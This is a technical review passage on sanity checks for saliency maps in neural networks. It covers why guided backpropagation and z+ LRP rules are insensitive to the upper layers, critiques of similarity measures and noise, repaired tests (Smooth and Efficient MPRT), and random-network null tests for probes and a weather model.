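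This toy network favors edges more than a real one does, because every unit adds to its score with the same positive weight. In a real classifier, some units raise a class's score and others lower it, and in a random network these contributions largely cancel. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved that the gradient map of a random network with one convolutional layer and many filters is approximately Gaussian noise. This is consistent with the gradient passing the parameter test.

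### Why guided backpropagation recovers the image

Guided backpropagation discards negative signals on the way back through the network, so they can't cancel positive ones. Nie and colleagues showed that in a random network the resulting map is approximately the image itself.

Take one patch y of the image, as a list of pixel values, and a filter w. The filter's unit is on if w · y > 0, which means that w points to the same side as y. The unit feeds the class score with some output weight V, and guided backpropagation keeps its contribution only if V is positive. If every weight is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation c, the average contribution of a filter is

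E[max(V, 0)] · E[w if w · y > 0, otherwise 0] = c/√(2π) · c/√(2π) · y/‖y‖

where ‖y‖ is the length of y. The sideways parts of the filters cancel, and what remains points in the direction of the patch. Putting all the patches back in place gives the image. The class doesn't appear anywhere in the result.

A patch of two pixels shows how guided backpropagation differs from the gradient. Let the patch be y = (1, 0), and let eight filters of length 1 point in evenly spaced directions. The four within 90° of y, at ±22.5° and ±67.5° from it, are on. Suppose the output weights are +1 for the filters at 22.5° and −67.5°, and −1 for the other two. The gradient is then (0, −1.08), at right angles to the patch. Guided backpropagation drops the two terms with negative weights and gives (1.31, −0.54), which is only 22.5° from the patch, and more filters would bring it closer.

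Besides normally distributed weights, the proof requires many filters and patches of equal length. Patches in photographs differ in length, and the formula scales them all to the same length, which evens out the contrast of the recovered image. The requirement for many filters is more realistic, since on the order of 1,000 filters of size 3 × 3 are enough for an error below 0.1 on a colour image. Small filters are essential. A network with 70,000 hidden units, each connected to every pixel of a 64 × 64 image, produced a worse picture than a convolutional layer with 64 filters.

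For trained networks, Nie and colleagues offer an argument and experiments, not a theorem. The first trained filters respond mostly to edges, so patches without edges leave their units inactive and drop out of the map, which therefore recovers only part of the image. In VGG-16, the map was almost the same whether the fully connected layers were trained or random, but it became blurry when only the first convolutional layer was random. They also changed a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network labelled it "busby", a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed greatly, but the guided backpropagation map hardly changed.

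So guided backpropagation depends on the early layers, which conflicts with the 2018 result that its maps stayed the same through the whole cascade. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, confirmed a bug in the 2018 code that had kept the maps of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM identical when the early layers were random. They found the same insensitivity to the later layers with their own code, so the bug does not explain that failure. But it may have contributed to the most striking examples, such as the bone radiograph whose map looked the same for an entirely random network.

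### Why some rules give every class the same map

Sixt and colleagues found that several other methods ignore the later layers, for a different reason. These methods use the z⁺ rule, a version of LRP that drops all negative contributions:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₕ zₕⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ, where z⁺ is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise

Each layer then multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries, and the whole backward pass is a product of such matrices. Every multiplication mixes the relevance further, a bit like stirring paint. Take a matrix that passes relevance between two units:

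A = [0.7 0.4; 0.3 0.6]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Start with all the relevance on the first unit, (1, 0), or all on the second, (0, 1), and apply A repeatedly:

| Layers passed | Starting from (1, 0) | Starting from (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) |

The gap shrinks to 30% of its size with each layer, and after a few more layers nobody could tell which unit the relevance came from. The product of the matrices is then practically a rank-one matrix, cγᵀ, where c and γ are fixed vectors. It turns any starting vector v into (γ · v)c, a multiple of c. The top of the network can change only the multiple, which disappears when the map is rescaled. If the 0.4 were −0.4, the two results would never align, so the negative entries preserve the information about which unit the relevance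 came from.

The theorem covers an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices that converges to a limit with no column of zeros and no two orthogonal columns. It applies to the z⁺ rule, and therefore to deep Taylor decomposition and excitation backpropagation, which use that rule. A real network has finitely many layers, so the extent of the collapse has to be measured. The collapse is fastest in fully connected layers. With 1 × 1 filters, it happens separately at each position because signals from different positions never mix.

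Sixt and colleagues measured the collapse by placing two random relevance vectors at a late layer, passing both back toward the input and computing their cosine similarity at each layer. They used 200 images with five random vectors each, on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network. Almost all the methods that change the backward rule reached a cosine of at least 0.99, and for the z⁺ rule the median exceeded 0.999999 even in the six-layer network. For a photograph showing both a cat and a dog, the z⁺ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically the same.

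Two of the methods, the original LRP rule and DeepLIFT, don't have this problem. The original LRP rule keeps negative contributions and is equivalent to gradient times input in a ReLU network, so its high similarity scores in the previous section's table probably come more from multiplication by the image. DeepLIFT compares each unit's output with its output for a reference image and lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that mixing, DeepLIFT developed the problem too, which is strong evidence that they had found the cause. The gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM also avoid the problem because they don't alter the backward rule, as do methods that only change the input and measure the output.

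A common compromise uses the original LRP rule in the fully connected layers and a z⁺-type rule in the convolutional ones. On VGG-16, randomisation changed the brightness of whole areas in the resulting maps but not the fine detail. On ResNet-50, the compromise did not prevent the collapse.

The theorem does not cover guided backpropagation, because with the extra ReLU the backward pass is no longer a product of fixed matrices. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, propose that guided backpropagation and the z⁺ rule align the map with the image in the same way, by filtering out terms that point away from the input. Their theorem for a single random layer assumes only that the weights favour no direction, so they need not be normally distributed. As they predicted, weights drawn from a ring gave about the same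 alignment in VGG-16 as normally distributed ones, and weights drawn uniformly from −1 to 1 gave less.

They also argue against the rank-one account because it implies that no change to the top layers can matter. When they set most of the top weights to zero instead of randomising them, the maps lost much of their content. So a method can be insensitive to random weights and still respond to other changes. This result is weaker evidence against Sixt and colleagues, though, because their theorem excludes matrices with empty columns or columns at right angles, and a matrix that is mostly zeros can easily have either.

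### A repair through competition between classes

Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, tried to remove the traces of the input image that appear in a map when the gradient is multiplied by the input. They noticed that a digit 3 was clearly visible in the gradient times input map for every class, including "7" and "5". Pixels that score highly for all classes do little to explain why the network chose a particular class.

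Their method computes gradient times input for every class. It keeps the chosen class's score for a pixel only if that score is positive and the highest of all the classes, or negative and the lowest. All other pixels get 0. If a pixel scores 0.5 for "3", 0.8 for "5" and 0.1 for "7", it gets 0 in the map for "3" because its score for "5" is higher.

Comparing scores across classes makes sense only if they are on the same scale, and completeness supplies one. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the image by λ multiplies the score by λ, so S(λx) = λS(x). Differentiating both sides with respect to λ at λ = 1 gives

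Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ = S(x)

so each class's pixel scores add up to its class score. Networks with biases don't satisfy this exactly, but on VGG-19 Gupta and Arora found a roughly linear relation between the two for a randomly chosen image.

In a random network no class has an advantage, so the rule keeps few pixels. Gupta and Arora put the chance that a pixel is blanked at 1 − 1/k for k classes. That counts only pixels where the class has the highest score. The rule also keeps pixels where the class's score is negative and the lowest, so about 2/k of the pixels should remain, or 0.2% with 1,000 classes. In a trained network the predicted class has a much higher overall score than the others, often two to four times as high, and enough of its pixels remain to form a map.

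With the competition, the map for VGG-19 went almost blank as soon as the top layer was random, while ordinary gradient times input still showed the bird. The competition also removed the digit from the map of a network trained on permuted labels. Applied to LRP on VGG-16, it removed much of the bird but not all. Gupta and Arora made these comparisons by eye. They judged the trained network's maps the same way and found them about as good as those of gradient times input.

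The repair also changes what the map means. Suppose a classifier distinguishes 100 breeds of dog, and fur raises the score of every breed. If some other breed's score depends on the fur slightly more than the beagle's does, the fur disappears from the beagle map. The map now shows which pixels favour the beagle over every other class, so it would mislead someone who wants to know everything the beagle score depends on.

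## Does a test result show that a method is good or bad?

Guided backpropagation failed the parameter randomisation test in 2018 and passed a modified version in 2021. Integrated gradients can pass or fail on the same network, depending on whether the experimenter keeps the signs of its scores. Critics have proposed several reasons why the results vary, some of which cast doubt on the failures and others on the passes.

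### Signs and black pixels

The first of the two Adebayo papers reported that integrated gradients maps for a digit classifier kept a rank correlation of nearly 1 during the cascade. *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly's reply, attributes this to the dropped signs and to the black pixels, which tie at zero in both maps. In their simulations, pairs of random positive vectors had a correlation above 0.8 when they shared zeros at half of the positions.

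When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the correlation between the trained network's map and the random network's map fell to zero. When they dropped the signs but left out the black pixels, it fell to about 0.4 as soon as the output layer was random, and stayed there. To find out why it went no lower, they multiplied digits by random vectors and correlated the products with each other, which gave an average of 0.424. The two networks' maps therefore resembled each other about as much as two random maps of the same digit do. These products are a fairer reference than Gaussian noise because they keep the part of the map that comes from the image.

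Adebayo and colleagues responded in their second paper by reporting the correlation both with and without signs. They pointed out that someone who only looks at the picture still can't tell the trained network from the randomised one. Sundararajan and Taly had partly conceded this, since people look at the pictures and not the numbers, and they recommended drawing positive and negative scores separately. In their own drawings, parts of a handwritten 8 flip from positive to negative as the cascade randomises more layers. The trained network's map marks whole strokes, while the randomised networks' maps look disjointed.

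The result therefore depends on both the method and how its output is displayed. Sundararajan and Taly claim only that this evidence doesn't show integrated gradients to be untrustworthy, and they examined just that one method on MNIST.

Rescaling the maps can also affect the result. Adebayo and colleagues used each map's most extreme scores to set its scale, but Binder and colleagues object that these scores vary too much to be used this way. Suppose one pixel in a 10,000-pixel map scores 10 and the rest score 1. If that pixel's score doubles to 20, dividing by the maximum lowers the other rescaled scores from 0.1 to 0.05. Binder and colleagues divide by the root mean square instead, so the same change lowers the other scores by only 1.5%. The choice of scale affects SSIM but not rank correlations.

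### The choice of task

If an image shows only a digit on a blank background, a correct map of a trained network highlights the digit. A correct map of a random network may highlight it too, because the image contains nothing else to respond to. The two maps then look alike even if the attribution method is faithful to both networks. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld suspect that this explains some of the 2018 failures. They think it could also happen with ImageNet, where many photographs show a single object in the centre.

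They describe the problem as confounding, which means that a common cause distorts a comparison. Their causal graph has four arrows:

T → X, T → M, X → S, M → S

T is the task, or more exactly the joint distribution of images and labels. X is the image, M is the choice between the trained and the random network, and S is the saliency map. The task affects both the network and the image, so there is a "back-door" path M ← T → X → S, which could link M to S even if the method ignored the network. The standard remedy is to make the comparison within each task and then average over tasks:

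Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · Pr(T = t | X = x)

where Mₜ is a network trained on task t and M′ is a random one. The 2018 tests included only natural tasks.

The graph doesn't quite describe the problem correctly. The back-door path runs through X, so comparing maps for one fixed image x already blocks it. The task matters simply because each task has a different trained network, and a method's map for the trained network can be nearly the same as its map for a random network on one task and very different on another.

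Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the trained network's map ought to differ from the random network's. In the first, they deleted the bottom half of each MNIST digit with probability ½ and trained a network to tell damaged digits from intact ones. An intact digit can occur both in this task and in ordinary digit recognition, so both tasks count in the formula. The guided backpropagation map of an intact digit is close to the random network's map when the network is trained on ordinary digit recognition, but clearly different when it is trained on the damage task.

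In a second experiment, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. They trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit, each to 99% accuracy. With both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient, each network's maps highlighted the object that determined its answer.

The third task used small photographs from ten ImageNet classes, divided into two groups of five. Each image paired one photograph from each group, in random positions, and the correct label was the class of the photograph from the first group. For example, a pair showing an espresso and a baboon was labeled "espresso". Yona and Greenfeld fine-tuned a ResNet-18 until it labeled about 77% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 20% for guessing. Its maps highlighted only the espresso. The maps for a random ResNet-18, and for one trained on ImageNet but not on the pairs,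 highlighted both photographs. This again held for both the gradient and guided backpropagation.

So guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned, but that doesn't make it suitable for every purpose. Yona and Greenfeld compared trained networks with entirely random ones, judging by eye. None of their tasks tests the best-documented weakness of guided backpropagation, which is that its maps hardly change when only the upper layers are random. Because of that weakness, an engineer who suspects damage near the output still can't use it to check.

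Yona and Greenfeld do not dispute that a saliency method used for debugging must depend on the model. They worry that the test is too easy once the task is well chosen. If two methods pass, the test gives no reason to prefer either. They suggest comparing methods one task at a time, on artificial tasks where the experimenter knows the correct map.

### Images and text

After randomisation, integrated gradients maps still show the outline of a photograph, but they show nothing similar for a sentence. Kokhlikyan and colleagues conclude that results for images do not carry over directly to text, so a failure on photographs is no reason to reject a method for a language model.

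The contrast between images and text depends heavily on the similarity measure. The paper uses SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text, which are hard to compare. Its appendix also reports signed rank correlations for both, and by that measure the results are much the same. BERT's median is close to zero, like Inception's, though its spread is wider. The difference between images and text therefore again depends on the dispute about signs.

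Kokhlikyan and colleagues also measured infidelity, the average squared error when a map is used to predict how small changes in the input will affect the score. For integrated gradients on Inception, infidelity was 2.8 for the trained network, about 1,200 after the second step of the cascade and 12.7 million after the third. For BERT it stayed below 10⁻¹⁶. Some of the increase may only mean that the random network's scores were larger, since the errors are squared. But Kokhlikyan and colleagues think that randomisation also made the network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier. When they replaced the ReLUs with a smooth alternative, Softplus, infidelity dropped considerably. If gradients become noisier, randomisation could change a gradient map a lot for a reason unrelated to the map's faithfulness.

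### Noise makes a method look sensitive

In the parameter test, low similarity counts as a pass, and noise lowers similarity. Binder and colleagues prove this for SSIM. Their Theorem 1 considers a patch at the same position in two maps, A and B, with fixed means and a covariance σ_AB that is not negative. The expected absolute SSIM is then lowest when the covariance is zero, and this minimum is at most

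C₂ / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

The proof follows from the two factors of SSIM. The first depends only on the means and never exceeds 1. The covariance appears only in the numerator of the second, so lowering it lowers SSIM. Suppose both patches have the same mean and a variance of 0.04, and C₂ is 0.0009, the usual value for maps scaled from 0 to 1. SSIM is 0.51 if the patches have a correlation of 0.5, which gives a covariance of 0.02, and 0.01 if they are uncorrelated.

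Maps filled with fresh random numbers have zero covariance on average, so they score almost perfectly despite containing no information about either network. The theorem excludes negative covariances, which can bring SSIM even closer to zero, but noise still has a very low SSIM when they are allowed. Switching to the Spearman correlation or the mean squared difference between rescaled maps doesn't help, because Binder and colleagues prove similar results for both.

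Many real saliency maps contain some noise. Suppose two methods respond to the network in exactly the same way, and without noise, each method's maps from before and after randomisation would have a correlation of 0.6. If one method adds independent noise to each map, with the same variance as the map itself, its correlation falls to 0.3. That method then looks much more sensitive to the weights, although the two methods differ only in their noise.

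This matters for the gradient, which fluctuates so much from pixel to pixel in deep ReLU networks that it statistically resembles noise, an effect known as gradient shattering. Binder and colleagues found that the mean squared difference for the gradient and integrated gradients came close to 2, the value for unrelated maps with a mean of zero, and they consider this suspicious. In the published version of their paper, they add that someone who tunes a method's settings to do well on the test may choose noisier maps.

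The noise argument applies only to passes. Independent noise can't make two maps more alike, so it can't explain why guided backpropagation failed.

### What survives when the top layers are random

Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same in the cascade, because much of the network does. They write the partly randomised network as

f(x, θ) = g(φ(x), θ)

where φ is the lower part, which is still trained, and g is the upper part, with random weights θ. If φ doesn't respond to a pixel, then f can't respond to it either, whatever the weights in g. A faithful method must give that pixel a score of about zero both before and after randomisation, which makes the two maps more similar.

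They illustrate this with LRP maps from VGG-16, keeping the trained weights up to layer 12 and randomising the rest with five different seeds. In photographs of a man holding a fish and of a golf course, areas such as the lake, skin and grass stayed irrelevant with every seed, while the outline of the fish and the golf ball stood out. Strictly, the argument covers only pixels that have no effect on φ. Grass presumably has some effect, so we can expect some similarity from the argument but can't work out how much.

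#### Skip connections

Networks such as ResNet have skip connections, which copy a layer's input and add it to the layer's output. If a layer computes h + F(h) and one randomises the weights in F, the copy of h still gets through. Binder and colleagues approximate the network as a sum:

f(x, θ) ≈ A(x, θ) + B(x)

Only A depends on the random weights. If the attribution method is linear, meaning that the map of a sum is the sum of the maps, the map of B stays the same.

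One experiment randomised a single convolutional layer near the top of ResNet-34. The network's 1,000 class scores before and after were clearly correlated, and the LRP map barely changed. When the map was split by path, the part that passed through the skip connection was practically unchanged, while the weaker part that passed through the random weights changed a lot. In this case, the stable map was correct, because the network was still computing much the same thing.

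That argument works well for randomising one layer at a time, but less well for the cascade, which starts by randomising the layer that computes the class scores. After that first step the network is no more accurate than chance, so we can't justify a stable map by saying that the output is stable too.

#### Large activations tend to stay important

Theorem 2 of Binder and colleagues considers how likely a set of small activations is to contribute more than a set of large ones to a single unit with random weights. It applies to any ReLU network, with or without skip connections. The unit's inputs from the trained part of the network fall into these two sets. No activation is negative, and each large one is at least K times each small one. The weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero.

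1. A set's contribution is the sum of its activations, each multiplied by a random weight. It is therefore normally distributed with mean zero, and its variance is proportional to the sum of the squared activations.
2. The ratio of two such contributions, small to large, follows a Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped but has much heavier tails than the normal. Its scale is at most √(n_S/n_L)/K, where n_S and n_L are the numbers of small and large activations.
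3. The probability that this ratio is at least 1 is therefore at most

½ − (1/π) · arctan(K · √(n_L/n_S))

For sets of equal size and K = 5, this probability is ½ − arctan(5)/π, or about 0.063. The proof in the supplement shows that this figure is conditional on the large set's contribution being positive. The theorem as printed describes the joint event, in which the large set's contribution is positive and the small set's is at least as big, which is half as likely, at about 0.031. If we ignore signs and compare only magnitudes, the small set's contribution is larger about 13% of the time.

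The result also depends on the sizes of the sets. With 25 times as many small activations as large ones, and K still 5, the bound rises to 0.25. Binder and colleagues therefore estimated K and the set sizes from the activations of ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0 on 1,000 photographs, comparing the top 5–15% of activations with the bottom 10–50%. The probabilities were low, partly because at least 30% of the activations are zero in most layers of ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121.

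Parts of an image that strongly activate the trained layers will probably still matter after the layers above are randomised. The step from one unit to a whole saliency map is less rigorous. It relies on the property that larger positive contributions to a unit receive larger scores, which has been proved for gradient times input, Shapley values (another way to divide a score among inputs) and one version of LRP. For entire networks, Binder and colleagues rely on experiments.

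If the argument is right, randomising from the bottom up should change the maps more, because it disrupts the strong activations first. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tested both directions on VGG-16 and ResNet-18 in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In either direction, randomising one layer reduced accuracy to about 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes. But SSIM fell faster from the bottom up for every method. Maps from guided backpropagation and LRP with the z⁺ rule, which had seemed almost insensitive to top-down randomisation, changed noticeably from the bottom up. The two methods' apparent insensitivity is therefore to the weights of the upper layers, as the theory of both predicts, and not to the network's weights in general.

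### The clash with occlusion tests

In an occlusion test, researchers cover the regions that a map scores highest and measure how much the class probability drops. Binder and colleagues did this for 1,000 ImageNet photographs, replacing the 30 highest-scoring regions one after another with patches from a blurred copy of the photograph. They expected the results to roughly agree with those of the parameter test, because both tests randomise something the map should depend on.

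The results were nearly the reverse. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients on all three networks, although guided backpropagation does much worse than those gradient-based methods on the parameter test. In the supplement to their paper, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) also report a difference between LRP and the gradient-based methods on 5,000 photographs from another collection, MSCOCO.

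This doesn't prove that the parameter test is wrong, and Binder and colleagues call occlusion an imperfect criterion. Covered images are partly implausible, and covering them differently would give different results. Binder and colleagues still prefer occlusion because it at least tests the trained network that people will use, whereas a network with random upper layers is never deployed.

Another reason for caution is that blurring a patch mostly removes its edges and texture. A map that only marks edges would therefore pick the patches where blurring does the most damage, even if it contained no information about the class. The comparison did not include an edge detector, which would have been a useful control because guided backpropagation produces similar maps. The ranking also uses each region's average score, which may put noisy maps at a disadvantage because positive and negative scores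 cancel. Noise could thus help a method on one test and hurt it on the other, which may explain some of the disagreement between the tests.

### Two repaired tests

Hedström and colleagues designed two variants of the parameter test to deal with these problems. The first, Smooth MPRT (MPRT stands for model parameter randomisation test), reduces noise before it compares the maps. It adds random noise to the image N times, computes a map for each noisy copy, and averages the maps, both for the original network and for the randomised one:

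q = ρ( (1/N) Σᵢ eᵢ , (1/N) Σᵢ êᵢ )

Here eᵢ and êᵢ are the two networks' maps for noisy copy i, and ρ is a similarity measure such as SSIM. The recommended value is N = 50, because larger values changed the results little.

Averaging raised the similarity most for gradient-based methods and hardly affected guided backpropagation, as the noise argument predicts. But the largest gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so the noise that averaging removes explains only about a tenth of the gap. Averaging also changes the method being tested, because averaging gradient maps over noisy copies is a different method, SmoothGrad. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that noise may be a real property of a method that users should know about.

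The second variant, Efficient MPRT, doesn't compare the maps pixel by pixel. It randomises the whole network at once, which avoids the question of layer order, and measures how much more complex the map becomes. To measure complexity, sort a map's scores into B bins, let pᵢ be the share of pixels in bin i, and compute the entropy:

ξ = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

The test result is the relative rise from the original map e to the randomised network's map ê:

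q = (ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e)

With four bins (Hedström and colleagues used 100), an original map with 85% of its pixels in one bin and 5% in each of the others has an entropy of 0.59. If the shares after randomisation are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the entropy is 1.28, so q is 1.18. A positive q counts in the method's favour, on the assumption that a faithful map of a random network is less orderly than one of a trained network.

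This handles pure noise well. Uniform random maps fill the bins almost evenly before and after, so q is about 0. In the experiments, a control that returned random numbers ranked lower than it did on the original test, but not always last. In some settings LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad scored slightly below it.

The drawback is that the histogram doesn't record where the scores are. If randomisation moved every score to a different pixel, the map would be unrecognisable, but q would still be 0. A similar problem can arise with a linear model, whose gradient equals its weights. If the trained weights follow a bell curve and we replace them with fresh draws from the same curve, the map changes completely but the entropy stays about the same. A result near zero on this test is therefore not evidence that a method is insensitive to the weights.

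Hedström and colleagues applied the entropy test to ten methods on four combinations of network and dataset, and no method was best on all four. The rankings also differed considerably from those of the original test. For example, guided backpropagation now ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad.

They then checked the reliability of the tests themselves. A reliable test should give stable results after a slight change to the image or network and different results after a disruptive one. They combined these properties into a score from 0 to 1 and calculated it for four groups of attribution methods on each of the four tasks. Some of the results, as means over the four groups, were:

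| Task | Original test | Smooth | Efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Fashion MNIST, LeNet | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

One of the two variants beat the original in all 16 comparisons, by between 0.001 and 0.14, though not all of the differences were statistically significant. The improvement was clearest on handwritten digits and slight on photographs.

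### Detecting insensitivity without ranking methods

Recent papers have only partly acted on the criticism. *Playing the Network Backward* leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism, but it keeps the Spearman correlation, which also favours noisy maps. *Hidden Monotonicity* acknowledges the shortcomings and uses its randomisation test, a single comparison, only as a complementary diagnostic, but it still says the version of its method with the lowest similarity performs best.

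*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) tests Ra-NEM, a method in which a second network produces the map from the classifier's internal representation. Its similarity after randomisation was 0.051, which the paper counts as a pass and as evidence that the maps depend on how the model works. A random map would also score close to zero, so the low similarity is convincing only together with a second measurement. Ra-NEM's maps were also the least affected by input noise of all the methods compared, which makes noise an unlikely explanation for the low score.

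Before rejecting a method that fails the test, an experimenter should also check that randomisation changed what the network computes for that image. Sarpong and Commey state that a map which doesn't change substantially is not explaining the model, but the ResNet-34 example is an exception, where the map stayed the same because the class scores did.

The two sides disagree on other points but accept much the same use of the test. Binder and colleagues agree that changing the parameters should change the model's behaviour and therefore the map. They would use the similarity score only as a binary test of whether randomisation had any effect, not to choose between methods that pass. Adebayo and colleagues proposed their tests to rule out methods for particular tasks, and hoped they would lead to more rigorous evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods". Hedström and colleagues found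 that all ten methods they tested, including guided backpropagation, pass by the binary standard because their maps all changed to some degree. If two methods both respond to randomisation, a similarity of 0.1 for one and 0.3 for the other doesn't show that the first is more faithful.

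## What do tests against random networks show for recent models?

Every similarity score in a parameter randomisation test depends on the random weights that the experimenter drew. If the maps of a trained and a random network have a correlation of 0.3, another draw might have given 0.1 or 0.5. An experimenter who uses many random networks can measure how much the score varies and calculate a p-value. Some recent papers do this or come close to it, while others still rely on a single draw.

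### From one random network to many

In December 2025, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposed a test that works for any interpretability method:

1. Choose a statistic T for how well an explanation fits the network it explains.
2. Run the method on the trained network and compute T.
3. Give the same architecture new random weights, run the whole method again, and compute T for the new explanation and the new network.
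4. Repeat step 3 B times and compute the empirical p-value.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the trained network's map directly with the random network's map. The test here computes T for each network from that network's own explanation, then compares only the values of T. The p-value is valid for any number of random networks B, but it can't fall below 0.048 with 20 networks or 0.0099 with 100.

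The paper's experiments all concern probes, which are simple classifiers or regressions that try to read some property from a model's internal activations. Each experiment used 100 random networks:

| Model and task | Random part | Result against random networks |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, sentiment of film reviews | Whole network | No layer significantly better |
| BERT, parts of speech | Whole network | Only the middle layers significantly better |
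| Pythia-160m, location of named places | Everything above the word embeddings | z-score of about 25 in the final layers |

In the sentiment task, probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none significantly beat the probes on random BERTs. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, because its advantage over the random networks grew towards the later layers, and a test on 1,000 sentences can miss a small gain.

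The experiment on place names used a narrower null that randomized only the layers of Pythia-160m, a small language model. It kept the trained word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word. A probe explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude from the embeddings alone, and about 38% after they passed through the random layers. It did clearly better with the trained layers. This null therefore isolates what the layers add to the embeddings.

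The minimum p-value matters when researchers run several tests. BERT has 12 layers, and testing each one separately creates 12 opportunities for a significant result to occur by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives 0.0042. No layer can reach this threshold with 100 random networks; at least 239 are needed. *Dead Salmons of Interpretability*, Hartman's interactive notebook based on the paper, simulates what happens without a correction. About 5% of the thousands of simulated brain-scan measurements, all pure noise, correlate with a made-up task at p < 0.05.

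The paper calls beating random networks a very low bar, because several incompatible explanations can do it. Suppose a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. A search for the smallest part of the network that reproduces its behaviour could return A alone or B alone, since each reproduces the output perfectly. A comparison with random networks can't decide between these two explanations, but changing each unit in turn shows that both are incomplete. Forcing A to 1 while the input is 0 makes the output 1, which the explanation with only B can't predict. Forcing B to 1 refutes the explanation with only A in the same way.

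### Choosing a statistic for saliency maps

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests a statistic for saliency maps but doesn't try it out. The statistic is the correlation between a map's scores and the effects of changing the corresponding parts of the input. It measures faithfulness, which is a problem because a method can also be faithful to a random network.

Take the linear model S = w · x again. Setting pixel i to zero lowers the score by wᵢxᵢ, which is exactly the score that gradient times input gives the pixel. The correlation is therefore 1 for the trained weights and 1 for every set of random weights. All B null values are at least as high as the observed one, so

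p = (B + 1) / (B + 1) = 1

and a perfectly faithful method gets the worst possible p-value. With this statistic, a small p-value means that the method is more faithful to the trained network than to random ones, which is a different claim from being faithful. To test whether a map reflects training, one needs a statistic that training should change. Examples are the share of the map that falls on the object, or the map's similarity to the maps of random networks.

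To test whether a result depends on training, the null also has to vary the model. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) tests whether patterns derived from models of gene activity match a reference network of which genes regulate which. It computes p-values from 999 random draws. Each draw leaves the models and their patterns unchanged and randomly rewires the reference network, keeping each gene's number of incoming and outgoing links. A small p-value shows that the match depends on the specific links and not just on how many each gene has. It doesn't show whether an untrained model would have matched equally well.

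### Similarity among random networks

One test with several random networks used a weather model. *GNN-VIEW* (Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for inspecting graph neural networks, which pass information between points on a map along fixed connections. The tool uses integrated gradients and gradient times input to trace a forecast for one place back to the model's inputs. The model has about 4.8 million inputs, from 166 fields such as temperature or humidity at a given altitude and time.

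To check the maps, they made five copies of the trained model with all weights random, each from a different seed. They then made four comparisons:

- the trained model's map with each random model's map
- the random models' maps with each other
- the trained model's map with the input
- the random models' maps with the input

The main case was the forecast for 27 August 2020, six hours after Hurricane Laura made landfall. For both temperature and rainfall, the trained model's integrated gradients map was less similar to the random models' maps than those maps were to each other. The same was true of the ranking of the 166 fields by their share of the map. The results were similar for 50 randomly chosen forecasts and for 50 of the model's worst ones, and gradient times input did about as well.

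The similarity among random models gives a baseline that a single comparison lacks, and it makes the result depend less on the similarity measure. Lucatelli and colleagues chose Pearson correlation over Spearman's because most scores in these maps are almost zero, which they expected to inflate a rank correlation. But a few large scores can dominate Pearson's correlation. Suppose two maps of 10,000 scores are independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, except for one score that is 100 in both. Their Pearson correlation is about 0.5, all of it due to that one score. The weather model could easily produce such a score, because a skip connection copies the forecast variable's own value from six hours earlier straight to the output, whatever the weights are. However, the skip connection raises the similarity of every pair of maps, whether or not one of the models is trained, so it can't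 explain why the trained model's map is less similar to the random models' maps than those are to each other.

Integrated gradients did better on the weather model than it does on photographs and digits, where its maps often keep the shape of the image. In the weather model, the spatial pattern of the maps had almost no correlation with the input. This may be because the baseline is the average climate instead of a black image. The factor (x − x′) is then positive in some places and negative in others, and there is no blank background to preserve. The input did have some influence on the ranking of the fields, with larger values tending to rank higher.

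Five random models are too few for a significant result on any single forecast. If the trained model were just another random one, each of the six models would be equally likely to have the map least like the others, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/6, or about 0.17. Reaching 0.05 would take 19 random models. Lucatelli and colleagues report significance tests paired by forecast, which show that the difference is consistent over 50 forecasts for one trained model and five random ones. Adding forecasts doesn't add random models, so the tests can't show how much the result would vary with new draws of weights.

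Noise in the trained model's map could also lower its similarity to the others, for the reasons Binder and colleagues gave, but a separate test makes this unlikely. Lucatelli and colleagues replaced inputs with their training averages, starting with those the map ranked highest, and measured how much the forecast changed. Integrated gradients identified influential inputs better than a random order did, which pure noise could not do.

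### How the similarity measure changes the result

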